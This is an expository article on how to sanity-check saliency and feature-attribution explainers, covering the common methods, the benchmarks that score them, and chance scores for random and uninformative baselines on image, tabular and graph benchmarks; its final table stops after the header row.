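# Sanity checks for saliency and attribution explanations: random baselines, model dependence and benchmark size

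## Saliency explanations and how benchmarks score them

A saliency explanation marks the parts of an input that mattered most to a machine-learning model's output, such as the pixels behind an image label or the entries on a form behind a refused loan. Engineers use these explanations to look for mistakes, such as a medical model relying on a hospital's watermark instead of the scan. Lenders can use them to give applicants reasons for a refusal. A wrong explanation can still look convincing, because the reader usually has no other view of what the model did. Sanity checks are simple tests of whether explanations can be trusted. One kind compares the explanations with random guesses, and another scrambles the model to see whether the explanations change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran checks of the second kind and found that some widely used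 methods were largely insensitive to the model they were meant to explain.

A model here is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_d$ and returns a number, such as the probability that a borrower defaults or a score for the label "dog". The function contains adjustable numbers called weights, which training sets so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. An attribution is a number assigned to one input feature to represent its importance to the output. An explainer is a procedure that takes a model and an input and returns an explanation, which is either the full set of attributions or a short list of the top features. A saliency map shows the attributions for an image as a picture.

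Suppose a lender's model has five features: income, existing debt, years in the current job, age of the oldest account, and number of recent credit applications. Only debt and recent applications affect its output. An explainer receives the model and one refused applicant's data, and names two features. Only one of the ten possible pairs is correct.

The example is a toy, but US lenders face a version of the task. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe the notice that a creditor must send after refusing credit, which has to state the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that groups a model's features into factors, computes each factor's contribution to the refusal, and names a fixed number of the largest. (In 2025 the federal consumer-finance regulator withdrew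 its guidance on how the duty applies to complex algorithms. The duty itself still stands.)

### The common explainers

The simplest explainer is the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the output changes as feature $i$ changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, drew its absolute value as a saliency map. They reasoned from a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. Close to any one image, a deep network is approximately linear, with the gradient as its weights.

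A gradient describes the model only close to the input, so it can miss a feature's importance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with a single feature, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is therefore zero, and the explainer assigns no importance to the model's only feature.

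Gradient times input, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$, multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. In a linear model, this product is exactly what the feature adds to the sum. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that in images, a sharp edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none there. A pixel with value zero always scores zero, so if black is zero, a black ball on a white background gets no attribution however much the model relies on it.

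Integrated Gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, compares the input with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line between the two and multiplies the average by how far the feature has moved from its baseline value. With $g_i(t)$ for the gradient of feature $i$ at the point a fraction $t$ of the way from $x'$ to $x$, the formula is:

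$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(t)\, dt$$

The attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In the one-feature network, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half. The attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which equals the change in the output.

SmoothGrad addresses a different weakness. Gradients can fluctuate sharply between two images that look identical to a person, and the resulting maps are speckled. SmoothGrad adds random noise $\varepsilon_k$ to the input $n$ times and averages the gradients:

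$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + \varepsilon_k)$$

Computers calculate a gradient by sending a signal backwards through the network, layer by layer, from the output to the input. Guided Backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, lets the signal pass through a ReLU only where the unit was active for this input and the arriving signal is positive. This makes the pictures much cleaner, but they are no longer gradients of any function, as its inventors note.

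Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards, but what it sends is the output value itself. Each unit $j$ divides its share $R_j$ among the units $i$ in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ times the weight connecting it to unit $j$. The total stays the same at every layer in this basic version, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) presents alongside several variants.

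Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer of an image network instead of at the pixels. This layer outputs a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, each showing where in the image some learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$. The map is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$, stretched to the size of the image. The grids are only 14 by 14 in two of the networks discussed in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), so their maps show only coarse regions.

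In their general forms, LIME and SHAP need no access to the model's internals. LIME switches random groups of features off, records the outputs, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to altered copies closer to the original. The fitted coefficients are the attributions. SHAP approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. Absent features need stand-in values, and the attributions depend on which values are chosen.

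Attributions from methods other than SHAP can also depend on the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey work through the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. Integrated Gradients with baseline $(0,0)$ gives each feature ½. With baseline $(1,0)$ it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Both results are correct, because each explains the change in output from a different baseline. Explainers also often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six explainers on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Benchmark designers have no agreed true attributions to score an explainer against, so they have had to find substitutes.

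### Scoring an explainer

The most direct substitute is planted ground truth, meaning features known to matter because someone built the data or the model that way. This is difficult to establish because a feature's presence in the data does not show that the model uses it. If X-rays from a cancer centre carry a timestamp in the corner, a model could use either the timestamp or the tumours. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in an earlier benchmark that paired dogs and birds with different backgrounds, whose designers held that a correct explanation should highlight the background alone. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the data and got high accuracy from the background alone, from the animal alone, and from both together.

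Their own procedure closes the loophole in two steps. First, in a two-class dataset, they keep each original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, so no model using only the original image content can expect an accuracy above $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$ the labels are random. Then they alter the images according to the new labels, for instance by stamping a watermark on every positive image. A model that clearly exceeds the accuracy limit must be using the alteration.

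The planted region has to cover every place where an alteration could appear. If positive images carry a watermark at the top and negative ones at the bottom, a model can recognise a negative image by the empty space at the top, and an explainer that highlights the empty space is right. With the region $F$ fixed, the score is the share of attribution that falls inside it, where $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$:

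$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

For a near-perfect model trained at $r = 0.5$, a good explainer should score close to 100%. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to separate pairs of similar bird species, each with one of five alterations (blurring, dimming, a colour shift, pixel noise or a watermark), and analysed the 70% that passed 95% accuracy. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. None came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% where the planted region covered 40% of the image. A map of random numbers would have scored about 40%.

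When an explainer returns a short list of features instead of a full map, a benchmark can score the list by precision and recall. Precision is the fraction of the named features that matter, and recall is the fraction of the features that matter that the explainer named. In the loan example, the explainer names two features and two features matter, so precision and recall are always equal, at 0, ½ or 1. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) also scores explainers against known answers, using synthetic tables in which the true attribution of every row follows from the formula that generated the data. Among other things, it measures how much attribution an explainer assigns to features that are pure noise.

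Planted ground truth gives an unusually clear answer, but only for an artificial model. A network that has learned nothing except a watermark may be easier or harder to explain than one trained on ordinary photographs. Removal tests avoid this problem because they can be run on the model being studied. They delete the features an explainer ranks highest, or keep only those, and measure how the output changes. Two common measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score after deleting the highest-ranked features, and a larger drop is better. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else, and a smaller drop is better.

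The loan model shows how much comprehensiveness and sufficiency can differ. Suppose it refuses anyone with high debt or many recent applications, and an applicant has both. One explainer names debt and applications, and another names debt and income. If we delete debt and income, the many applications still produce a refusal, so comprehensiveness gives the second explainer zero. It gives the first full marks, because deleting debt and applications removes both grounds for refusal. If we keep only debt and income, the refusal stands because high debt alone is enough, so sufficiency gives the second explainer a perfect score even though it names income instead of applications. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two metrics can even rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They take this as a sign that the metrics test different claims, and that the choice between them should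 depend on the explanation's purpose.

In a deletion test, a photograph with grey squares over the deleted pixels resembles nothing the network saw in training, and Sundararajan and colleagues warned that the score might fall for that reason alone. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explainers on deletion tests also depends heavily on what replaces the missing pixels. One remedy, ROAR, trains a new model on data with the features already removed, so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. But Zhou and colleagues object that the new model may do just as well with some other feature, which would make the feature that the original model used look worthless.

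The remaining family of scores uses marks that people have drawn on images, usually a box or an outline around the object. In the pointing game, an explainer scores a hit if the brightest point of its map lies on the object, and its accuracy is hits divided by hits plus misses. Intersection over union treats the brightest region as a predicted outline and divides its overlap with the true one by the total area the two cover. These scores are easy to compute wherever annotated images exist, but they measure agreement with a person's idea of the relevant area, which may differ from what the model has learned. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a cabbage butterfly whose label depended partly on the leaf it sat on. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that if a classifier relies on such context, the metric penalises an explainer for reporting it faithfully.

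### Three faults that are easy to confuse

An explainer may score no better than chance, as Zhou and colleagues showed with beer reviews. They assigned labels at random, then changed every article in the positive reviews to "the" and every article in the negative ones to "a". A text model learned to use the articles and exceeded 97% accuracy. They then treated its attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the model's summary of a review, as attributions. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Over eleven training runs they received 10.3% on average, still very little for the only words that carried any information about the label.

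Attention weights depend on the trained model because it computes them, but some other explainers produce much the same output whatever the model has learned. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, the maps from Guided Backpropagation barely changed. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a model. An explainer with this fault can still earn a high score. In the loan example, an explainer that always names debt and recent applications gets every case right, but it would name the same two features for a model that depends on income and years in the job.

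An explanation can also depend on the model and still be useless. For example, an explainer could add up all the model's weights and use the last digit of the total to pick one of the ten pairs. Scrambling the weights would usually change the answer, which is all that a randomization test checks, but the answer would have nothing to do with lending. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat such tests as necessary but not sufficient.

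The digit-picker would score at chance, so a benchmark would expose it. But an explanation can score perfectly and still leave out what an applicant needs to know. Suppose an applicant with heavy debts and no recent applications receives a notice that names both features. The notice describes the model correctly, and it would score perfectly on a benchmark that plants those two features. However, as Shanklin and colleagues describe the law, these notices are meant partly to show people where their applications fell short, and this applicant can't tell from hers that debt was the whole problem.

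### What "benchmark size" means

A benchmark can be large in three ways. It can have many candidates per case, which are the possible answers an explainer could give. The loan example has five features, and so ten pairs, while each bird image in the benchmark of Zhou and colleagues has 50,176 pixels. A benchmark can also have many test cases or many trained models. The bird benchmark used 100 test images per class and 100 trained models.

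How easy it is to guess well depends on the number of candidates and how many of them count as correct. More test cases give a steadier average for the models in the benchmark, but finding out whether a result carries over to other models requires testing more models. In the loan example, an explainer that always names debt and recent applications would be right for all 10,000 applicants run through the one loan model, because its fixed answer happens to match that model.

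## Calculating the score of a random explainer

In the loan example, a random explainer picks two of the five features at random. Of the ten equally likely pairs, one contains both correct features, six contain one correct feature, and three contain none. The expected precision is therefore $(1 \times 1 + 6 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 3 \times 0)/10 = 0.4$. A more lenient benchmark might count an explanation as a success if it names at least one correct feature. The random explainer would then succeed 70% of the time without using any information about the model.

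Both figures are chance scores, meaning the expected score of a random explainer on a given benchmark and metric. For many metrics, the chance score depends only on the number of features $d$, the number of correct features $r$, and the number of features $k$ that the explainer names.

### Precision and hit rate

Each feature that a random explainer names has probability $r/d$ of being correct. Among $k$ named features, the expected number of correct ones is $kr/d$, and dividing by $k$ gives the expected precision:

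$$\mathbb{E}[\text{precision}] = \frac{r}{d}$$

The number of named features cancels out, so it doesn't affect a random explainer's expected precision. Naming more features does raise its expected recall, which is $k/d$.

For the chance of at least one hit, it is easier to count the misses. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ features from $d$, and $\binom{d-r}{k}$ of them use only incorrect features. The chance of a hit is everything else:

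$$P(\text{at least one hit}) = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-r}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}$$

With five features, two of them correct, this gives $1 - 3/10 = 70\%$, as before. If $k$ is larger than $d - r$, there aren't enough incorrect features to fill the list, so a hit is certain.

A chance-corrected score puts benchmarks with different chance scores on one scale:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{\text{maximum} - \text{chance}}$$

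The correction rescales scores so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score becomes 1. The table applies the formulas to benchmarks where two features are correct and the explainer names two. The last column gives the corrected score for a reported hit rate of 80%.

| Features | Expected precision | Chance of a hit | Chance of naming both | 80% hit rate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 70% | 10% | 0.33 |
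| 10 | 20% | 37.8% | 2.2% | 0.68 |
| 100 | 2% | 4.0% | 0.02% | 0.79 |

The corrected score can be read as the fraction of cases in which an explainer reliably finds the right answer, if it picks features at random in the rest. With five features, an explainer would reach 80% by reliably finding the answer in a third of cases, since $\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.7 = 0.8$. With 100 features, it would need to do so in 79% of cases. A real explainer may not work like this, but the comparison gives a sense of how much of an 80% hit rate could be luck. The correction also magnifies sampling error when the chance hit rate is high. With five features, it divides by 0.3, so an error of three percentage points in the hit rate becomes an error of 0.1 in the corrected score.

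Adding features makes guessing harder if the number of correct features stays the same, as in the table, but guessing can get easier if the numbers of correct and named features also grow. With ten features, four of them correct and four named, a random explainer gets a hit 92.9% of the time, which is more than in the five-feature example. With 100 features, twenty correct and twenty named, its hit rate is 99.3%. An explainer with an 80% hit rate on the ten-feature benchmark would do much worse than chance, with a corrected score of −1.8.

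A random explainer's expected score depends on the share of candidates that are correct and on how lenient the metric is. In the benchmark with ten features and four correct ones, expected precision is 40%, the same as in the loan example, but the chance of naming exactly the right four is 1 in 210.

Research on feature selection, the task of choosing which features to keep before further analysis, shows the same effect on real data. *Worse than Random* (2026) compares selection methods with a random choice of features. Two of the methods clearly beat the random choice on madelon, a synthetic dataset with a few relevant features among many noise features. Random choice was harder to beat on image data. According to the study, this is probably because neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, so the methods choose many redundant pixels from the same regions while a random choice covers the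 whole image. Redundancy makes $r$ hard to define, because a pixel next to the "correct" one may serve just as well.

### Other metrics have other chance scores

Many benchmarks score the full set of attributions instead of a short list, often with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one correct and one incorrect feature in which the correct feature has the higher attribution, with ties counting as half. A random explainer is equally likely to rank either feature higher, so its expected AUROC is 0.5 for any $d$ and any $r$. Correcting for chance therefore always turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.6.

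Average precision depends on $d$. To compute it, go down the ranking from the top, note the precision of the list so far at each correct feature, and average these values. If only one feature is correct and it sits at rank $j$, the average precision is $1/j$. Under random ranking, every rank is equally likely, so the expected value is

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{d}\right) = \frac{H_d}{d}$$

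where $H_d$ stands for the sum in brackets. The strictest common metric is an exact match of the whole ranking. There are $d! = d \times (d-1) \times \dots \times 1$ possible rankings, so the chance of an exact match is $1/d!$.

The chance scores with one correct feature are as follows, except in the last row, where the whole ranking has to be right:

| Metric | 5 features | 10 features | 100 features |
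|---|---|---|---|
| Top feature is correct | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average precision | 0.457 | 0.293 | 0.052 |
| Exact full ranking | 0.0083 | 0.0000003 | almost 0 |

With five features, a random ranking has an expected average precision of 0.457, even though it puts the correct feature first only a fifth of the time. The metric gives a score of 1/2 when the correct feature is ranked second and 1/3 when it is third, and in a list of five these partial scores raise the average.

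When several features are correct, the expected average precision is higher. A feature at rank $i$ is correct with probability $r/d$. If it is, each of the $i-1$ features above it is correct with probability $(r-1)/(d-1)$. Adding up the expected precisions over all ranks and dividing by $r$ gives

$$\frac{1}{d}\left[H_d + \frac{r-1}{d-1}\,(d - H_d)\right]$$

For the loan example, this is 0.59.

A random explainer's expected share of attribution inside a planted region equals the share of the image that the region covers. In the bird experiments by Zhou and colleagues, that share was 40%, so SHAP's score of 69% becomes $(0.69 - 0.40)/0.60 = 0.48$ after correcting for chance. In their beer reviews, the 8.6% of attention that went to the articles becomes less than 0.01 after correction.

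### Checking the formulas on small tables

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark for tabular data that includes a random explainer alongside six common ones. Several of its datasets have few features. COMPAS (records of criminal defendants) has seven, Pima (diabetes) has eight, and Give Me Some Credit (borrowers at risk of financial distress) has ten.

Part of the benchmark uses logistic regression models, which turn a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Agarwal and colleagues use the weights as the true attributions. One of their metrics, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top $K$ features that the explanation shares with the true attributions. With $d$ features, a random explainer's expected agreement is $K/d$, and averaging over $K = 1, \dots, m$ gives a chance score of $(m+1)/(2d)$.

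Agarwal and colleagues write that they average over all possible values of $K$. The chance score would then be a little over one half on every dataset, and 0.571 on COMPAS, but their random explainer scored only 0.209 on COMPAS. That score is consistent with $K$ stopping at a quarter of the features, rounded up, which for COMPAS gives $m = 2$ and a chance score of 0.214. The same rule comes close to the random scores on the other datasets. A reader who relied on the written description would conclude that SHAP's score of 0.311 on COMPAS is far below chance, when it is above chance. Running a random explainer through the same code is a useful check on the formula.

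The table compares the calculated chance scores with the feature agreement that Agarwal and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Features | Random, calculated | Random, reported | Gradient times input | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 7 | 0.214 | 0.209 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.999 |
| Pima | 8 | 0.188 | 0.154 | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.985 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 0.200 | 0.197 | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.954 |
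| Adult Income | 13 | 0.192 | 0.188 | 0.359 | 0.363 | 0.924 |

On Pima, SHAP scores less than 0.01 above the calculated chance score. Its lead over the random explainer's measured score is about 0.04, but that measured score is a noisy estimate because the dataset covers only 768 people.

The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all score 1.000 or within a rounding error of it. This follows from how the benchmark defines the truth. In a logistic regression, the gradient is the list of weights multiplied by a single positive number, so it always ranks the features in the same order as the weights. (The benchmark runs Integrated Gradients without its final multiplication by the input, which makes it an average of gradients.)

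The use of the model's weights as ground truth also helps to explain how SHAP and gradient times input can score below chance on Give Me Some Credit. Scores from random guessing scatter around chance, so a score well below chance over many cases suggests a systematic mismatch. Both explainers depend on the borrower's feature values as well as on the weights. A feature with a large weight and a value near zero ranks high by weight but low by its contribution to the weighted sum. Both explainers can therefore describe the model correctly and still rank features differently from the benchmark's ground truth.

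Other metrics in the same tables support this reading. Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if the explanation also gives it the right sign. This halves the chance score, because a random explainer gets half the signs wrong. On Give Me Some Credit, the random explainer scores 0.098, gradient times input 0.124 and SHAP 0.140. Both explainers now score above chance, although their explanations are the same. The signs were probably easy to get right, though, because Agarwal and colleagues scale the features to run from 0 to 1, and multiplying a weight by a positive number never changes its sign.

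Rank agreement also requires a shared feature to hold the same position in both rankings. Its chance score is $1/d$, or 0.143 on COMPAS, where SHAP scores 0.134 and gradient times input scores 0.142. Both are therefore at chance, even though their feature agreement is clearly above it. Pairwise rank agreement, the fraction of feature pairs in the right order, has a chance score of one half. On a home-equity loan dataset with 23 features, SHAP's pairwise agreement of 0.603 is about 0.2 after correcting for chance.

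The chance score for removal tests and similar tests can't be calculated from $d$, $r$ and $k$ alone, because it depends on how the model responds. Agarwal and colleagues add a little noise to the features an explainer ranks highest and measure how far the prediction moves. On Give Me Some Credit with a neural network, the prediction moves by 0.026 for randomly chosen features, 0.053 for those chosen by SHAP and 0.102 for those chosen by the gradient. On Adult Income, the figures are 0.069, 0.068 and 0.230, so SHAP does no better than random selection there. Small amounts of noise favour the gradient, which measures this kind of local sensitivity. Correcting a score for chance would require both a measured chance score and an estimate of the best achievable score, which is unknown.

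### Counting candidates in a graph

These benchmarks also commonly use graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds. A graph neural network makes predictions from graphs, and an explainer usually assigns an attribution to each edge. The edges are therefore the features, and $d$ is the number of edges that could have influenced the prediction.

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) introduced both a widely used explainer and the synthetic graphs on which later researchers have tested their own explainers. BA-Shapes is a random network of 300 nodes with 80 small house-shaped patterns, called motifs, attached to it and some random edges added as noise. Each house has five nodes and six edges. The model has to predict whether a node belongs to a house and, if so, whether it sits at the top, middle or bottom. Tree-Cycles attaches rings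 of six nodes to a branching tree as its motifs, and Tree-Grid attaches three-by-three grids. For a node inside a motif, the benchmark treats the motif's edges as correct and all other edges as incorrect.

A graph neural network with three layers uses only information from within three steps of a node, so a random explainer can choose from the edges within that distance. Guessing six correct edges in Tree-Cycles would be very hard if it had to choose from the whole graph, which has 1,950 edges by the published count. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 19 edges within three steps of each node in Tree-Cycles, 34 in Tree-Grid and 1,106 in BA-Shapes.

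If a neighbourhood has 19 edges and six are correct, a random explainer that names six edges has an expected precision of 32% and a 93.7% chance of including at least one correct edge. If the neighbourhood has 1,106 edges and six are correct, the expected precision is 0.5% and the chance of including at least one correct edge is 3.2%.

GNNExplainer needs a limit on the size of its explanation, and on the synthetic graphs Ying and colleagues also set this limit to the size of the true motif. *PGM-Explainer* (2020) similarly has every explainer return as many nodes as the motif contains. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, object that this leaks information, since a real user wouldn't know the size of the right answer. Knowing the size rules out most guesses, since a set of 19 edges has 524,288 subsets but only 27,132 of them contain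 exactly six edges. For a fair comparison, a random explainer should therefore be given the size if the other explainers are.

### Measured random scores on the graphs

Ying and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with a gradient method and with attention weights, but not with random guessing. Lucic and colleagues included a random method as a sanity check. Their explainer, CF-GNNExplainer, looks for the smallest set of edges whose removal changes the model's prediction. The random method deletes each edge with probability one half, repeats this hundreds of times, and keeps the smallest deletion that changes the prediction. Because this random search has access to the model, it is a stronger baseline than pure guessing.

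The table shows the accuracies that Lucic and colleagues report. They describe an explanation as correct if it removes only motif edges, but the numbers look more like the average share of removed edges that lie in the motif. On Tree-Grid, for example, GNNExplainer's accuracy stays at 0.78 or 0.79 whether it removes one edge or five.

| | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid | BA-Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif edges | 6 | 12 | 6 |
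| Average edges near a node | 19 | 34 | 1,106 |
| Motif edges divided by that average | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| Random search | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| GNNExplainer, removing one edge | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| GNNExplainer, given the true motif size | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On the two tree-based graphs, GNNExplainer does about as well as the random search or worse. Lucic and colleagues point out that it was not designed for this task, since it looks for edges that preserve a prediction rather than edges that change it. On BA-Shapes, where guessing is hardest, GNNExplainer's top edge is correct about three times as often as expected from the random search. CF-GNNExplainer's raw scores are nearly identical across the graphs. Correcting them with the random search as the chance level gives 0.84, 0.83 and 0.95.

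The random search also scores far above the simple ratios in the table, partly because it has access to the model and partly because the ratios understate chance precision when neighbourhoods vary so much in size. Suppose one house has 10 edges within three steps and another has 2,000. The average is 1,005, which suggests a chance precision of 0.6%. But chance precision is 60% for the first house and 0.3% for the second, so the true average is about 30%. Benchmark designers should calculate chance precision for each test case and then take the average.

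Another result from Lucic and colleagues gives a rough idea of the true values. They tested a rule that ignores what the model has learned and removes every edge except those immediately around the node. Because the rule removes most of the neighbourhood, its accuracy should be close to the share of motif edges in the neighbourhood. It scored 0.45 on Tree-Cycles, 0.72 on Tree-Grid and 0.18 on BA-Shapes. GNNExplainer, given the true motif size, scored only slightly higher, at 0.46, 0.74 and 0.24.

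### High AUROC with few correct edges

GNNExplainer looks much better on AUROC, the metric its inventors used. *Preserve, Promote, or Attack* (Sun, Valente and colleagues, 2021) lists its AUROC as 0.925 on BA-Shapes, 0.948 on Tree-Cycles and 0.875 on Tree-Grid, compared with 0.882, 0.905 and 0.667 for the gradient method. All of these are well above 0.5. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) scores explanations the same way.

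AUROC has a fixed chance score, but it can be high even when the top-ranked edges are wrong. For a BA-Shapes node with 1,106 nearby edges, six of them correct, an explainer might rank 55 incorrect edges first, then the six correct ones, then the rest. Each correct edge ranks above 1,045 of the 1,100 incorrect ones, so the AUROC is 0.95. Yet the top six edges are all incorrect, and the average precision is about 0.06.

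Himmelhuber and colleagues found that GNNExplainer's AUROC on house nodes was between 0.93 and 0.98, while its area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision approximates, was only 0.51 to 0.69. For nodes in the rings of Tree-Cycles, the two values were 0.71 and 0.55.

The precision-recall values also need correcting for chance. With six correct edges out of 19, a random explainer's expected average precision is 0.41, so the score of 0.55 on ring nodes corrects to about 0.23. The expected value is much lower on house nodes. Even if a typical house node had only 35 edges nearby, it would be 0.25, and the lowest house score of 0.51 would correct to about 0.35. Ranking the two graphs by raw score therefore puts them in the wrong order.

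Recall depends heavily on how many edges the explainer keeps. Himmelhuber and colleagues report that GNNExplainer's recall on ring nodes rises from 0.52 to 0.97 when it keeps 20 edges instead of six. But the average neighbourhood in Tree-Cycles has only 19 edges, so keeping 20 usually means keeping every edge, and a random explainer would score about the same. On house nodes, keeping 20 edges raises recall to between 0.75 and 0.98, which would be much harder for a random explainer to match.

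Results for the same explainer also vary between studies. GNNExplainer's AUROC on Tree-Cycles is 0.948 in the list by Sun and colleagues and 0.71 in the experiments by Himmelhuber and colleagues. *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reran it and reports 0.540 on Tree-Cycles and 0.499 on BA-2motifs, another synthetic benchmark. Differences in the trained models or in the edges scored could explain the variation. In the same rerun, another explainer, PGExplainer, scores 0.133 on BA-2motifs, which is much lower than guessing would produce. Reversing its ranking would give 0.867.

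### When the motif is the wrong answer

All these calculations assume that the model uses the motif. Himmelhuber and colleagues tested this by giving their model only part of the graph and measuring how uncertain its prediction became. For nodes in the middle of a house, the prediction was slightly more certain with the full neighbourhood than with the house alone. Given only the triangle that forms the roof, or only the square below it, the model still predicted correctly in nearly all cases. If the model relies on the triangle, an explainer that names only the triangle's three edges is correct. It would have perfect precision but a recall of one half, because the benchmark counts all six edges of the house as correct.

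The six edges that GNNExplainer ranks highest are often not enough to preserve the model's prediction either. When Himmelhuber and colleagues kept only those edges, the prediction changed for 66% of the nodes at the top of a house. They recommend searching for the smallest pattern that produces the right prediction with low uncertainty and using that as the ground truth.

Removal tests don't need a planted answer, but researchers still have to measure how well random guessing does on them. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) gives edges random scores and compares the results with those of real explainers. Most explainers beat the random scores, but DeepLift did worse than random on BA-Shapes. In *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021), random edges did better than every tested explainer on a metric called unfaithfulness. This may reflect a problem with the metric as much as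 with the explainers, since a useful metric should separate a good explanation from a random one.

*GInX-Eval* (2023) shows how a removal test can fail to distinguish a random explanation from a correct one. On most of its datasets, removing random edges harmed the model's performance about as much as removing the ground-truth edges, partly because a random selection includes some ground-truth edges. Removing edges from outside the ground truth had no such effect.

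## Choosing uninformative explainers as baselines

A random explainer shows what score is possible on a benchmark by chance. An explainer can also beat chance without using the model, for example by highlighting the middle of the image when the correct pixels are usually there. Benchmark designers can check for this by running several uninformative explainers, which use nothing the model has learned. Each relies on a different shortcut, so a high score from one of them points to a particular weakness in the benchmark.

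| Baseline | What it uses | What a high score indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random scores for every input | Nothing | Guessing is easy |
| One random ranking for all inputs | Nothing | The same features are correct in most cases |
| Centred blob | Position in the image | Correct pixels tend to be near the middle |
| Edge filter | Contrast between neighbouring pixels | Correct regions have sharp outlines |
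| Raw input | The feature values themselves | Correct features tend to have large values |

The SHAP software library includes the first two. Its random explainer draws attributions from a normal distribution, either separately for each input or once for all inputs.

These two baselines have the same expected score, but the score varies by different amounts between runs. In the loan example, with fresh guesses for 10,000 applicants, the average precision is within 0.01 of the chance score of 0.4 in nearly every run. With a single reused pair, the precision depends on one draw and could be 0, 0.5 or 1. It therefore makes sense to try many fixed rankings and report the best score as well as the average. The best fixed ranking in this example always names debt and recent applications, and has a precision of 1.

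An image's pixels can be ranked in too many ways to search them all. But photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, so a centred blob is a good fixed guess.

### Pointing at the centre

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game, which scores only the brightest point of each map. It included a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. This baseline was correct 69.5% of the time on the photo collection PASCAL VOC 2007, averaged over object categories, and 27.7% of the time on COCO, where many photos contain several kinds of object.

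Zhang and colleagues also scored a harder subset, in which the target objects cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other kind of object is present. Pointing at the centre still scored 42.6% on VOC. A random point would land on the target less than 25% of the time, though the game's 15-pixel margin of error would raise that somewhat. Much of the centre's score therefore seems to come from how people compose photographs.

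Most explainers beat the centre baseline, but LRP scored slightly below it on VOC with one of the three networks, at 68.1% on all images and 41.3% on the harder ones.

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) repeated the experiment with new code. The table gives its results for VGG16, then a widely used image network. The corrected columns use the chance-correction formula with the centre's score in place of the chance score.

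| | VOC, all | VOC, harder | COCO, all | VOC, all, corrected | COCO, all, corrected |
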